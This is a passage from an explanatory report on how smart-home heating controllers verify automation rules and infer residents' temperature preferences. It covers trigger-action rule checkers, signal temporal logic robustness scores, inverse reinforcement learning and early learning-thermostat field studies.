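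3. It writes a rule for each of those events. No device can stop rain from starting, so the software looks for an action that leads straight out of the forbidden state. The rain stopping would do, but no device can command that either, which leaves closing the window.

The result is two rules: "if it begins to rain while the window is open, close the window" and "if the window opens while it is raining, close the window".

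The window is still open in the rain for a moment before the rule closes it. AutoTap treats this as a passing state and assumes that actions take effect at once and never fail. A little rain on the sill hardly matters, but in the nursery the same assumption would ignore the panel's warm-up time. The hazard table allows for that time by starting the heating at 16.5 °C.

Zhang and colleagues ran the software on 158 sets of properties that participants had written correctly, and it produced rules that satisfied 157 of them. It failed on the remaining set, which required an oven door to close and lock as soon as someone called Bobbie entered the kitchen, because it could respond to an event with only one action. The result shows that turning correct properties into working rules is largely a solved problem for simple devices. The test did not include properties that participants had written incorrectly.

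### Sensible rules that conflict

Most homes with automation collect rules from several people over several years, and each rule can make sense on its own. *TAPFixer* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a home where one rule turns the heater on when the room falls below 16 °C and another opens a window. On a cold day, the open window cools the room, which starts the heater. The draught can also keep the room from reaching 24 °C, so a rule triggered at that temperature never runs, and the heater may stay on after everyone has left. AutoTap would probably miss this interaction because it links two devices only if a rule mentions both, and here the window affects the heater through the room's air temperature.

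Yu and colleagues' software, TAPFixer, adds such links to its model. It covers nine physical channels, including temperature, smoke and humidity, and uses a range for how strongly each device affects each channel. A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, then tests a property such as "if nobody is home, the heater is off". If the rules can break the property, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in the violation.

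To find a repair, the software enlarges the model with conditions and rules that the household doesn't have yet. It then runs the checker on the opposite property, "if nobody is home, the heater is on". Any counterexample is a sequence in which the heater is off in an empty home, so it contains a possible repair. The software discards repairs that would require different weather and tests the rest against the other rules. In this case it adds the rule "if everyone leaves, turn the heater off" and restricts the original heating rule to times when someone is home.

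Yu and colleagues tested TAPFixer on 1,177 published rules and 53 properties, drawing 110 random groups of 15 to 30 rules. It repaired 4,544 of 5,244 violations (86.65%). The rest failed because of errors in the underlying solver, repairs that needed a numerical condition, or models that grew too large. Random groups of rules are not real homes, so these figures are better evidence of how well the repair method works than of how often households have such problems. But when 23 people wrote rules for one fictional home, the most common fault was again a link through the surroundings, typically between a window, an air conditioner, a heater and an electric blanket.

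A repair is also limited by the property it is meant to satisfy. In the example home, turning the heaters off whenever nobody is in would let the landlord's pipes freeze during a week's holiday in January. If the software uses the adults' phones to tell who is home, it would also turn the heat off while a grandmother is babysitting the baby.

The order of commands causes other conflicts. *Knox* (Menezes, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an outdoor camera that should never film in the dark, so the porch light or the floodlight must be on whenever the camera is. One routine turns on the camera and the porch light at 8 p.m. Another turns the porch light off at 1 a.m., and a third turns the floodlight off after ten minutes without motion. The Knox system lets people write the safety clause separately from the routines, and checks the whole collection whenever someone adds a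 clause or a routine.

Checking every possible order is difficult because there are so many. Three routines of three commands each can interleave in $9!/(3!)^3 = 1{,}680$ ways. Knox instead checks each combination of how far the routines have got, called a "cut". Each routine can be at one of four points, so there are only $4^3 = 64$ cuts. If no routine has set a device yet, or if two have set it differently, the software assumes whichever value is worse for the clause.

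Menezes and colleagues prove that this method misses no violation within their model, though it also raises some false alarms. In tests small enough to check by brute force, fewer than 4% of the reported cuts were false alarms. They compared Knox with TapChecker, an earlier tool that examines routines in pairs. Even after they extended TapChecker to examine three routines at a time, it missed up to 12.2% of the conflicts.

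The guarantee is strong but applies only within a narrow model, in which only commands change a device's state, nothing breaks, and clauses cannot mention time. Knox could therefore check that no combination of routines sets the nursery thermostat below 16 °C, but not that the nursery stays at 16 °C, since a room cools without any command. Menezes and colleagues themselves cite *A WARNING*, a 2021 post on the SmartThings forum. Its writer woke to find a room at 40 °C and the seedlings in it cooked, because the automations that should have turned a heater off and a fan on had not run. Checking the rules would not have prevented this failure.

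*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives up the guarantee to cover more kinds of conflict. In one example, a robot vacuum passes the motion sensor in an entrance hall. Under one rule, motion there means someone is home, and another rule unlocks the front door by day when someone is home. The vacuum can therefore unlock the door, even though no rule mentions both. The system stores the home as a knowledge graph, a network of rooms, devices and rules with labelled links such as "the running vacuum affects the motion sensor". A language model receives the part of the graph that describes the apartment, looks for conflicts and proposes repairs. A resident has to approve each repair.

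Marghalani and colleagues tested SHACR on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, where 88 of the rules were involved in conflicts. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of real conflicts found with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 language model, scored 0.59 when given only the text of the rules and 0.66 when also given seven worked examples. Adding the graph raised its score to 0.79 without the examples and 0.95 with them.

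The 0.95 figure includes a run with no false alarms, which Marghalani and colleagues call likely optimistic outside their test set. Before the worked examples were added, SHACR found only 52% of the conflicts that pass through a shared quantity such as room temperature, the kind that heaters are most likely to cause. After a repair, its automatic check looks for contradictory commands to the same device. A heater and a window that keep triggering each other involve no such commands, so passing the check proves little about them. Marghalani and colleagues suggest leaving direct contradictions to a formal checker and using the language model for the rest, which seems sensible.

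### Temperatures and the robustness score

An LTL property is either true or false, so a rule that the nursery must stay at 16 °C or above fails in the same way at 15.9 °C and at 9 °C. Rounding can also hide a failure. TAPFixer rounds fractional values before checking them, so 15.7 °C, rounded to the nearest degree, would become 16 °C and pass.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously. Its operators carry time limits, so $G_{[0,8\text{h}]}(T \ge 16)$ means that the temperature $T$ stays at or above 16 °C for the next eight hours. Besides a verdict, it gives a robustness score, written $\rho$, which measures how far the readings are from breaking the property or how badly they have broken it:

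$$\rho(T \ge c,\ t) = T_t - c$$

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

The score of an "always" rule is its lowest score at any moment in the period, and the score of an "at some point" rule is its highest. Joining two rules with "and" gives the lower of their scores, joining them with "or" gives the higher, and adding "not" to a rule reverses the sign of its score.

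Suppose the property is "the baby's room stays at or above 16 °C" and the readings are 18.2, 17.1, 16.4 and 15.7 °C. Subtracting 16 from each gives 2.2, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.3. The lowest difference, −0.3, is the score, and because it is negative, the room violated the property, by 0.3 °C at worst. After the third reading the score was still positive, at 0.4, but it had fallen with each reading, which an engineer could use as a warning.

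If the maker is willing to allow short dips, the property can be $G\,F_{[0,30\text{min}]}(T \ge 16)$, which requires the room to be at 16 °C or above at some point in any half-hour period. If the readings are ten minutes apart and the room is at 16.2 °C from the next one onward, the score is +0.2. The same night passes this property but fails the other, so someone has to decide whether a short dip matters.

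The score doesn't reflect how long the room is too cold, so a minute at 15.7 °C and a whole night at 15.7 °C both score −0.3. If the sensor can be half a degree out, a score of +0.3 doesn't show that the room was warm enough. The score also measures distance from the limits rather than comfort. For the full band from 16 to 24 °C, it is highest at exactly 20 °C, so a controller that tried to maximise it would hold the nursery there whatever the adults preferred. Testers can still use the score by searching simulated homes for conditions that push it below zero.

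### What the formulas leave out

People don't write down everything they want. In the survey by McCall and colleagues, 92% of participants rated home safety as an important goal for their automations. But when participants described the purpose of their automations in their own words, 69% of the answers mentioned comfort and convenience, and fewer than 6% mentioned safety. McCall and colleagues conclude that people expect a home to be safe and private without having to say so. A checker that tests only what the residents wrote would miss these expectations.

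*Exploring and Complementing End-Users' Requirements in IoT-enabled Systems* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of language-model agents that try to infer what residents want but haven't stated. From the rule "above 24 °C, turn on the cooling", the agents infer that the resident wants the room between 18 and 24 °C. They then add a rule that heats it below 18 °C, along with safety goals such as fire monitoring. Compared with earlier methods, this raised the rule-set completion rate by 43 percentage points and cut logical conflicts by more than 21. But the resident never mentioned 18 °C, and a household that can't afford that much heating would get a rule that looks just like one it had asked for.

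Exceptions are a problem because $G$ allows none. Participants in the *AutoTap* study could have occasional exceptions in mind, but the templates gave them no way to express them. Yu and colleagues point out that "close the windows when it rains" conflicts with "open the windows when there is carbon monoxide". An engineer can write this exception into the formula, as $G(\text{raining} \wedge \neg\,\text{CO alarm} \rightarrow \text{window closed})$, or rank carbon monoxide above rain, as TAPFixer does. Both methods work only for exceptions that someone has anticipated. An engineer might not anticipate, for example, that someone would air the nursery in January while the baby is in the bath, which could violate the 16 °C property without harming anyone.

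Formulas can reveal a disagreement but not resolve it. If one adult wants the bedroom at 18.5 °C or below at night and the other wants at least 20.5 °C, AutoTap would report that no set of rules can satisfy both. Knox makes a similar check before it examines any routine. The household then learns about the conflict in advance. TAPFixer goes further by ranking properties, but it ranks them by hazard and device, and Yu and colleagues put properties of equal rank in random order. For the two adults, a random order would be no fairer than following whoever set the thermostat last.

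The most dangerous gap comes from conditions that no sensor measures. Suppose the maker wants $G(\text{baby in nursery} \rightarrow T \ge 16)$, but the home has no baby sensor, so an engineer writes $G(\text{motion in nursery} \rightarrow T \ge 16)$ instead. While the baby sleeps, the sensor detects no motion, so the "if" part is false and the rule holds at any temperature. The log of a freezing nursery would therefore pass. Dropping the condition and requiring at least 16 °C at all times is safer, although it wastes some energy when the baby is away.

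Devices can also end up in states that nobody thought to rule out. In *Learning from your mistakes*, a thread on the Home Assistant forum, an owner describes waking after a short power cut to find the air conditioner and the fireplace both running. The owner suspected that a relay had switched the fireplace on when the power returned, and added logic to turn it off at night. A property that forbids running both at once would also cover the daytime, provided the system can read whether the fireplace is really on.

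### Who writes the rules when there is only a dial

The people in these studies had a screen and a menu. The adults in the example home have a dial, a button and a light, so they cannot enter a property at all. The controller may learn some of their preferences from what they do, but the maker has to write the formulas, and the dial fills in one number. A typical formula might be

$$G(\text{room occupied} \rightarrow T \ge d - 1)$$

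where $d$ is the position of the dial. Turning it changes $d$ and nothing else. The maker has already decided which rooms the formula covers, what counts as occupied, whether one degree too cold is acceptable, and what happens when the energy supplier asks for less heating at the same moment.

There are good reasons to leave this work to the maker. In the survey by McCall and colleagues, most attempts to fill in a temperature template failed, and an engineer can test a formula before a household uses it. The research systems also allow ready-made properties. Menezes and colleagues let safety clauses come "prebaked" with the home, and participants in the *TAPFixer* user study picked properties from a prepared list.

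The drawback is that the maker writes the same formulas for every home. The example controller's defaults include a lower temperature at night, so the maker chose when night begins. A nurse who works late shifts would come home to a living room at 17 °C, and could turn up the dial but not change when night begins. The maker's defaults are the whole specification for households that hardly touch their controls, like some in the UK radiator trial.

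## Inferring preferences from what people do

The dial sets one number in formulas that the maker wrote. To learn anything more about the household, the controller has to use preference inference, which means using people's actions rather than their words to estimate what they want. In the example home, the evidence is mostly dial turns and motion readings.

Most research on this problem builds on reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the behaviour that scores highest under a reward function, a formula that rates outcomes such as warm rooms and low bills. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour scores highly.

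### From behaviour to a reward function

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for machines. A reward function often describes observed behaviour much more briefly than direct imitation would, and it can apply to situations the machine has never observed. A heating controller that imitated its user would learn to set 19 °C at seven on a weekday, whereas one that learned a reward function weighing warmth against cost could also work out what to do if the price of electricity doubled.

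The calculation takes several things as known: the possible states of the home, the actions open to the adults, how each action changes the state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step that people have to wait for it. Only the reward function is missing. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a general procedure for finding it, which would go like this in the example home:

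1. Treat the adults' dial turns as the solution to a decision problem with an unknown reward function.
2. Choose a form for the reward, such as $-w_1 \times$ (degrees from the preferred temperature) $-\ w_2 \times$ (cost of heating), and guess the preferred temperature and the weights.
3. Work out what someone with that reward would do.
4. Compare this with what the adults did, and change the guesses to reduce the difference.
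5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the difference is small enough.

If the guessed weight on cost is too high, the simulated person in step 3 leaves the dial at 17 °C, while the real adults turn it to 19 °C. The next guess then gives cost less weight.

Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) explains that they also added a penalty that favours small rewards. These steps help choose among the rewards that fit, but they add no evidence about the household.

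### The noisy-rational model

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. Real people forget the dial, misread it or knock it with an elbow, and under that assumption every such slip counts as a considered choice. Much of the later work uses the noisy-rational model instead, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a) \propto \exp(\beta U(a)), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

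Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the person chooses option $a$, $U(a)$ is how much they value it, and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what they value more. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the option they value most. Suppose an adult values 19 °C one unit more than 21 °C and has to choose between them. With $\beta = 1$ the adult picks 19 °C 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 3$, 95% of the time. If a choice has effects for hours, $U(a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from then on.

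Because $\beta$ and $U$ appear only as a product, the formula gives the same predictions if one doubles and the other halves. Someone who cares a lot about the temperature but finds the dial confusing can therefore produce the same record as someone who hardly cares and uses the dial perfectly. The first person needs a better dial, while the second would probably prefer a lower bill.

The model also assumes that mistakes are random and so cancel out over time. Kempton's interviewee Bill repeatedly made the same mistake, turning his thermostat up high to warm the house faster. A controller using the noisy-rational model would interpret such a regular mistake as a preference.

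### An exception or a lasting preference?

One evening, someone in the example home turns the heat down. They may have a lasting preference for cooler evenings, or the turn-down may be an exception, meant for one occasion, from which the device should not learn. Suppose the maker knows from other homes that a first turn-down reflects a lasting preference with probability 0.2 and an exception with probability 0.8. The controller returns to its old setpoint each day, so anyone who wants a cooler evening has to turn the dial again. On each later evening, that person turns it down again with probability 0.9 if the preference is lasting and 0.1 if the first turn-down was an exception.

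After a second turn-down, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{lasting}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

and after a third

$$P(\text{lasting}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9^2}{0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.162}{0.170} \approx 0.95$$

Each repeat multiplies the odds of a lasting preference by $0.9/0.1 = 9$. If nobody had touched the dial on the second evening, the probability would have fallen to 0.03.

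The noisy-rational formula gives the figures 0.9 and 0.1 for someone for whom $\beta$ times the difference in value between the two settings is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. For a less reliable person the figures might be 0.7 and 0.3, and three turn-downs would then raise the probability to only 0.58. The probability the controller computes after three evenings therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how carefully people use a dial.

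Suppose a guest who likes a cool room stays for a week and turns the heat down every evening. A lasting preference would produce exactly the same dial turns, so a controller that considers only lasting preferences and one-off exceptions will wrongly become almost certain of a lasting preference. The table compares this controller with one that gives a week's visit a prior probability of 0.05, reducing the exception's prior from 0.8 to 0.75.

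| Evidence so far | Lasting preference, if the controller ignores visits | Lasting preference, if it considers them | Week's visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn-down | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Two | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Three | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Seven | 0.99999 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Seven, then an evening without one | 0.9999 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

During the week, a lasting preference stays four times as likely as a visit, however often the guest turns the dial, because both explanations predict the same turns. Their predictions differ only on the evening after the guest leaves. A controller that doesn't account for visits needs six evenings with the dial untouched to get back to 0.2.

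Both columns assume that the controller keeps returning to its old setpoint. If it starts lowering the heat by itself after the third evening, nobody has to turn the dial, so the controller gets no more evidence. After the guest leaves, an untouched dial could mean that the adults are content or that they are cold and have not worked out why. The controller can detect its mistake only if someone turns the heat up. A button that marks a turn of the dial as an exception, described in a later section, would help more than observing any number of further evenings.

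### When several explanations fit

Suppose the adults hold the home at 18 °C all winter. They may like 18 °C, or they may want 20 °C and be unable to afford it. Both rewards lead to the same thermostat settings as long as the price of electricity stays the same. If the price halved, a household that was saving money would turn the heat up, and one that liked 18 °C would not. Observing people under more varied conditions can resolve this kind of ambiguity, but a home with a single fixed tariff may never provide those conditions. Other ambiguities are harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled, because doubling leaves the order of the options unchanged.

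In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the ambiguity is deeper, because the observer doesn't know how rational the person is either. The paper splits a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's reasoning and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. When an adult turns up the heat in a cold room, at least four pairs fit:

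- The adult likes warmth and acts sensibly to get it.
- The adult hates warmth and reliably does the opposite of what would serve that preference.
- The adult wants nothing at all and turns the dial out of pure habit.
- The adult values each dial turn for its own sake and acts perfectly on that.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and showed that preferring simpler pairs does not help. Adding a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner turns a program for the sensible pair into a program for its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. The last two pairs on the list are probably simpler still. Their programs only have to reproduce the behaviour, whereas a realistic account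 of a person also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that any reasonable language can express the minus signs briefly. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless, since people routinely judge one another's wishes and often agree. But they think people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

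For a heater, it is easy to write down the assumption that people turn up the heat because they want to be warmer, and few households would object to it. They are more likely to disagree about whether someone who keeps the bedroom at 15 °C is thrifty or is neglecting their health. The maker has to decide such questions in advance, and the dial turns cannot show that the decision was wrong.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

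*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows mathematically when a roughly correct model of people gives roughly correct preferences. If the algorithm assumes that people act optimally, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong preferences. If it uses the noisy-rational model instead, a wrong value of $\beta$ still gives the right ranking of every possible course of action. Even when people depart from that model's formula, the algorithm still finds the best course of action, provided that what people do most often in each situation is the best thing to do there.

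Neither model is reliable if it is wrong about how the person thinks the world works, or about how much they discount the future. A standard algorithm would make the first mistake with Bill, because it would assume he knew how a thermostat works. The second mistake is also hard to avoid, because the maker can only guess how much an adult who is cold now discounts a heating bill due next month.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the resulting errors can be. Their distance between reward functions runs from 0, when two rewards rank all courses of action identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor can produce an error of at least 0.5, at which the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one.

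The reason is a kind of bookkeeping that behaviour can't reveal. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over time, each addition cancels the previous one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The extra term's discounted total depends only on the starting state, so a person with discount factor $\gamma$ behaves the same with or without it. If the algorithm uses a slightly different factor $\gamma'$, the total also includes a remainder of $(\gamma - \gamma')\sum_t \gamma'^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$. Even if $\gamma - \gamma'$ is tiny, $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, so the remainder can outweigh everything the person really wants.

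Small errors in the record of behaviour can do similar damage. Suppose an adult chooses 19 °C on 51 evenings out of 100 and 19.5 °C on the other 49. Recording two of the 19 °C evenings as 19.5 °C would reverse the inferred preference. This may not matter much, since someone so evenly split probably doesn't mind which setting they get. But the record would look the same if the adult cared a lot and couldn't work the dial.

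These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and a heater's maker does not have to allow for all of them. Assuming that each person has one preferred temperature per room and some concern about cost rules out most of the troublesome rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions as a possible remedy, but point out that the true reward has to be among those that remain. Someone who wants the hallway warm only on nights when the baby wakes would not fit the maker's assumptions, and the controller would infer the closest reward that does.

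### People who are still finding out what they like

New parents often don't know what temperature suits the nursery. They may try 21 °C, then 18 °C, and settle on 19 °C after a few weeks. A controller that counts all these settings equally will treat the experiments as preferences.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. In one version, the only assumption is that the average amount the person loses by not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the person's latest choice is their favourite. If the best choice depends on the situation, the observer does this separately for each situation and needs to see each one at least once.

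But they also prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much such a person prefers one option to another. Parents who have settled on 19 °C leave the dial there every night, so the controller gets almost no evidence of whether 17 °C would be slightly worse or unbearable, which matters when the energy supplier asks for an hour with less heating. If the person instead keeps choosing in the noisy-rational way while their own estimates improve, their occasional choices of worse options show how the options compare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows $\beta$ can then estimate the rewards from how often the person picks each option.

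Following the latest choice therefore works well while parents are still experimenting, but badly when a guest is staying. The controller cannot distinguish these cases from the dial alone, because in both the setting differs from last month's.

### Other places to look for evidence

A device can infer people's preferences from the effects of their past actions, even if it did not observe those actions. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe a robot that enters a room with an unbroken vase in the way. The vase would probably be broken if nobody cared about it, so people have evidently been walking around it. Their algorithm simulates what people with different possible reward functions would have done before the robot arrived, and gives more weight to the reward functions that would have left the room as the robot found it.

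A robot vacuum cleaner could apply the same reasoning to a half-finished jigsaw on the floor. The researchers tested the idea in small simulated worlds, where the algorithm had an exact model of how people's actions changed the room. In a real home, a jigsaw may be on the floor because someone treasures it or because nobody has tidied up. A panel heater has less evidence to use. If a bedroom was at 16 °C when the controller first started, the adults might like it that way, or the old heater might just have been broken.

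Another approach is to turn past actions into rules that people can read. *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, 2022) describes a system called Trace2TAP that does this. For each action, such as switching on a lamp, the software finds sensor readings that tend to change at about the same time, and others that are unusually predictable when the action happens. It then generates every rule based on those readings that would have reproduced at least 30% of the person's own actions. Finally, it groups similar rules, ranks them and lets the person choose.

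Zhang tested the system for four months in seven university offices. The sensors and devices recorded about 1.2 million events, including 4,405 in which people operated devices by hand. The software generated 1,578 rules for 18 actions from this data. The participants chose 32 of the rules, which covered 16 of the actions. Ten of the chosen rules would have reproduced fewer than 40% of the person's past actions, so a system that installed only the closest match would have missed many rules that people wanted.

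The interviews showed why past behaviour was a poor guide to preferences. People switch off the light before they leave because they can't do it afterwards, but they would be happy for it to go off once they had gone. More than half of the chosen rules would at least sometimes have responded to an event recorded after the person had already acted. One participant often forgot to turn on a lamp she wanted on, so a rule that suited her appeared to produce many false alarms. In a pilot study, the software proposed turning a lamp on when the temperature was high, because the lamp had been heating a temperature sensor beneath it.

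The participants could reject that rule because they saw it on a screen. In the example home, nobody would see it, and the controller would have to choose among hundreds of candidate rules by itself. Each office in the study also had one main occupant, and five of the seven participants were computer scientists, so rules for a family's heating would probably be harder to find.

The maker's own reward function can also serve as evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the observation that designers choose a reward that works in the situations they have in mind. The device should therefore treat the written reward $\tilde{R}$ as a clue to the intended one, $R^*$:

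$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V(\tilde{R}, R^*)\big)$$

Here $V(\tilde{R}, R^*)$ is the value, according to $R^*$, of the behaviour that $\tilde{R}$ produces in the designer's test environments. This is the noisy-rational model again, with the designer making the choice.

Suppose the maker who told the controller to keep the home's average temperature at 19 °C had tested the system only in open-plan flats, where every room has nearly the same temperature. "Keep the average at 19 °C" and "keep every room at 19 °C" lead to the same behaviour there, so choosing the first is no evidence that the maker didn't mean the second. In a home with closed doors, rooms at 21, 21 and 15 °C satisfy only the first instruction, while three rooms at 19 °C satisfy both. A cautious controller would therefore keep all three rooms, including the nursery, at 19 °C.

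Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this effect in a simulated world where the robot avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to mention. The method works only if the intended reward is among those the device considers. Caution also uses energy, because a controller that tried to satisfy every reward the maker might have meant would heat empty rooms all winter.

### What the household energy studies measured

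Recent studies apply these methods to household energy, but the behaviour they learn from is not always human. In *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cofler, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026) used smart-meter data from real Italian homes for May to July of 2021, 2022 and 2023. They grouped the households and inferred a reward function for each group to see how its use of electricity for cooling changed during the energy crisis. Some groups changed temporarily, some were still behaving differently in 2023, and some hardly changed. Groups that were similar in income and surroundings but used electricity at different times of day also responded differently.

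A sharp price rise can separate thrift from taste. But the summer of 2022 was also one of Italy's hottest in recent years, so the effects of price and heat overlap. The data included a thermal comfort index based on the local weather, but this doesn't show how comfortable residents felt indoors. The researchers also had to estimate from electricity use which homes had air conditioning. A lasting fall in cooling could mean that people had found they were comfortable with less, or that they still couldn't afford more. Cofler and colleagues therefore describe the rewards as implied by the model. The rewards apply to groups of households, so they are too coarse for setting one family's heating.

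*HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers rewards from the decisions of an "expert" program, not from residents' behaviour. The expert had calculated near-optimal heating, cooling and battery schedules from past data. In simulation, the method cut energy costs by 9.59% to 33.08% compared with other learning methods and needed less than a quarter of the data. This shows that inverse reinforcement learning can recover a useful policy from an expert that follows a clear objective, but not whether it can do so from people, who follow one much less consistently.

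*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) describes a system that learns from comfort feedback and manual overrides. It kept occupied rooms in the desired range with few overrides, and did reasonably well even without occupancy information. One test scenario supplied perfect predictions of occupancy, which no real home could provide. The number of overrides is also a doubtful measure of success, since people stop overriding a device both when they are satisfied with it and when they give up on it.

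Studies with real occupants suggest that preferences are harder to infer. Ihianle found that they varied so much between participants that no single prediction method worked best for everyone, and chose a separate model for each person. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a 30-day trial of a learning controller in which occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. They did so three times, twice when both the setpoint and the room were at 18 °C, the temperature the occupant had said they preferred.

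### Whose actions count

All these methods assume that one person, or a group acting like one person, produced the behaviour. Suppose one of the adults works from home near the hallway and makes eight of every ten dial turns, always to 18 °C. The other makes two, always to 21 °C. A controller that averages the turns settles on 18.6 °C, while one that gives the two adults equal weight chooses 19.5 °C. The averaging controller gives the adult near the dial more influence because they walk past it more often.

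The noisy-rational model can make this worse. Even if both adults know exactly what they want, their settings on a shared dial look like those of one person who usually wants 18 °C and makes many mistakes. The controller can fit the settings at 21 °C by lowering its estimate of $\beta$, and will then treat the second adult's wishes as noise. This interpretation fits better the more often the first adult turns the dial.

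*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning different people's preferences separately. The method first learns what each value means in a given setting, then how much weight each person gives it. In a home, the values might be warmth, cost and quiet. The paper tests the method on simulated firefighting and route choice, where the data identified who made each decision. A home device may lack this information, because a dial doesn't record who turned it and motion sensors can't reliably tell one adult from another.

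Even people who agree can mislead a device if they don't know what it has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, give the example of a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the mugs go, and another, who was out at the time, later teaches it the same thing. They had the robot show each teacher what it had learned in the meantime, using pairs of examples in order of preference. In a study with 101 people, each of whom took turns with a simulated second teacher, the robot ended up with a more accurate understanding of the task when the examples were chosen to correct the person's beliefs about the robot. The example home has only one light for such messages. Both teachers in the study had the same goal, so it doesn't show what a device should do when they disagree.

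Even if the controller could identify everyone perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. They could weight the adults equally or give more weight to whoever is in the room. Under either rule, a controller that learns preferences only from dial turns would give the baby's preferences no weight. The maker has to put the baby's needs into the reward function by hand or protect them with a limit, such as the 16 °C minimum in the nursery.

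## What happened when thermostats learned from their owners

In October 2011 the American company Nest Labs released the first mass-market thermostat in the United States that used machine learning. It inferred its owners' preferences from how they turned the dial, and those turns were ambiguous in the ways that the theory of inference predicts. Researchers, energy companies and Nest Labs then studied the thermostat in real homes.

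The first model had two automatic features. Auto-Schedule turned the owner's temperature changes into a weekly schedule, which it drew up in about a week and then kept revising. It did not take into account who was home, what they were doing or the weather. Auto-Away switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty home when the thermostat's motion sensor detected no movement for about two hours.

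### The first owners

Between February and September 2012, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households, ten of which also kept a diary for three weeks. The thermostat cost $249, compared with $30 to $40 for an ordinary programmable one, and the sample reflects this. Most participants were affluent and technically skilled, and in 18 of the 19 households the main user was a man. If these owners couldn't work out what the device was doing, less enthusiastic owners would probably have struggled too.

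Most of the owners liked the thermostat, largely because its display and app were much better than what they had before. They were divided about the learning. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of those nine kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

One owner was content with his thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to visit, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat treated the change as a daily habit. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. Yang and Newman proposed letting owners mark such changes as exceptions.

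Another owner, who lived alone in Arizona, was working at home when the room warmed to about 27 °C because Auto-Away had classified the home as empty. He set the temperature back to 23 °C and switched Auto-Away off, but he wasn't sure this would be enough, so he walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out. He still left Auto-Away off, because he expected it to go wrong again.

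In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away also sometimes stayed off when everyone was out, wasting energy on an empty home. In one household, this went on for several days during the hottest week. An owner in Texas first suspected that Auto-Away had stopped coming on because his family had cancelled it so often. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting movement.

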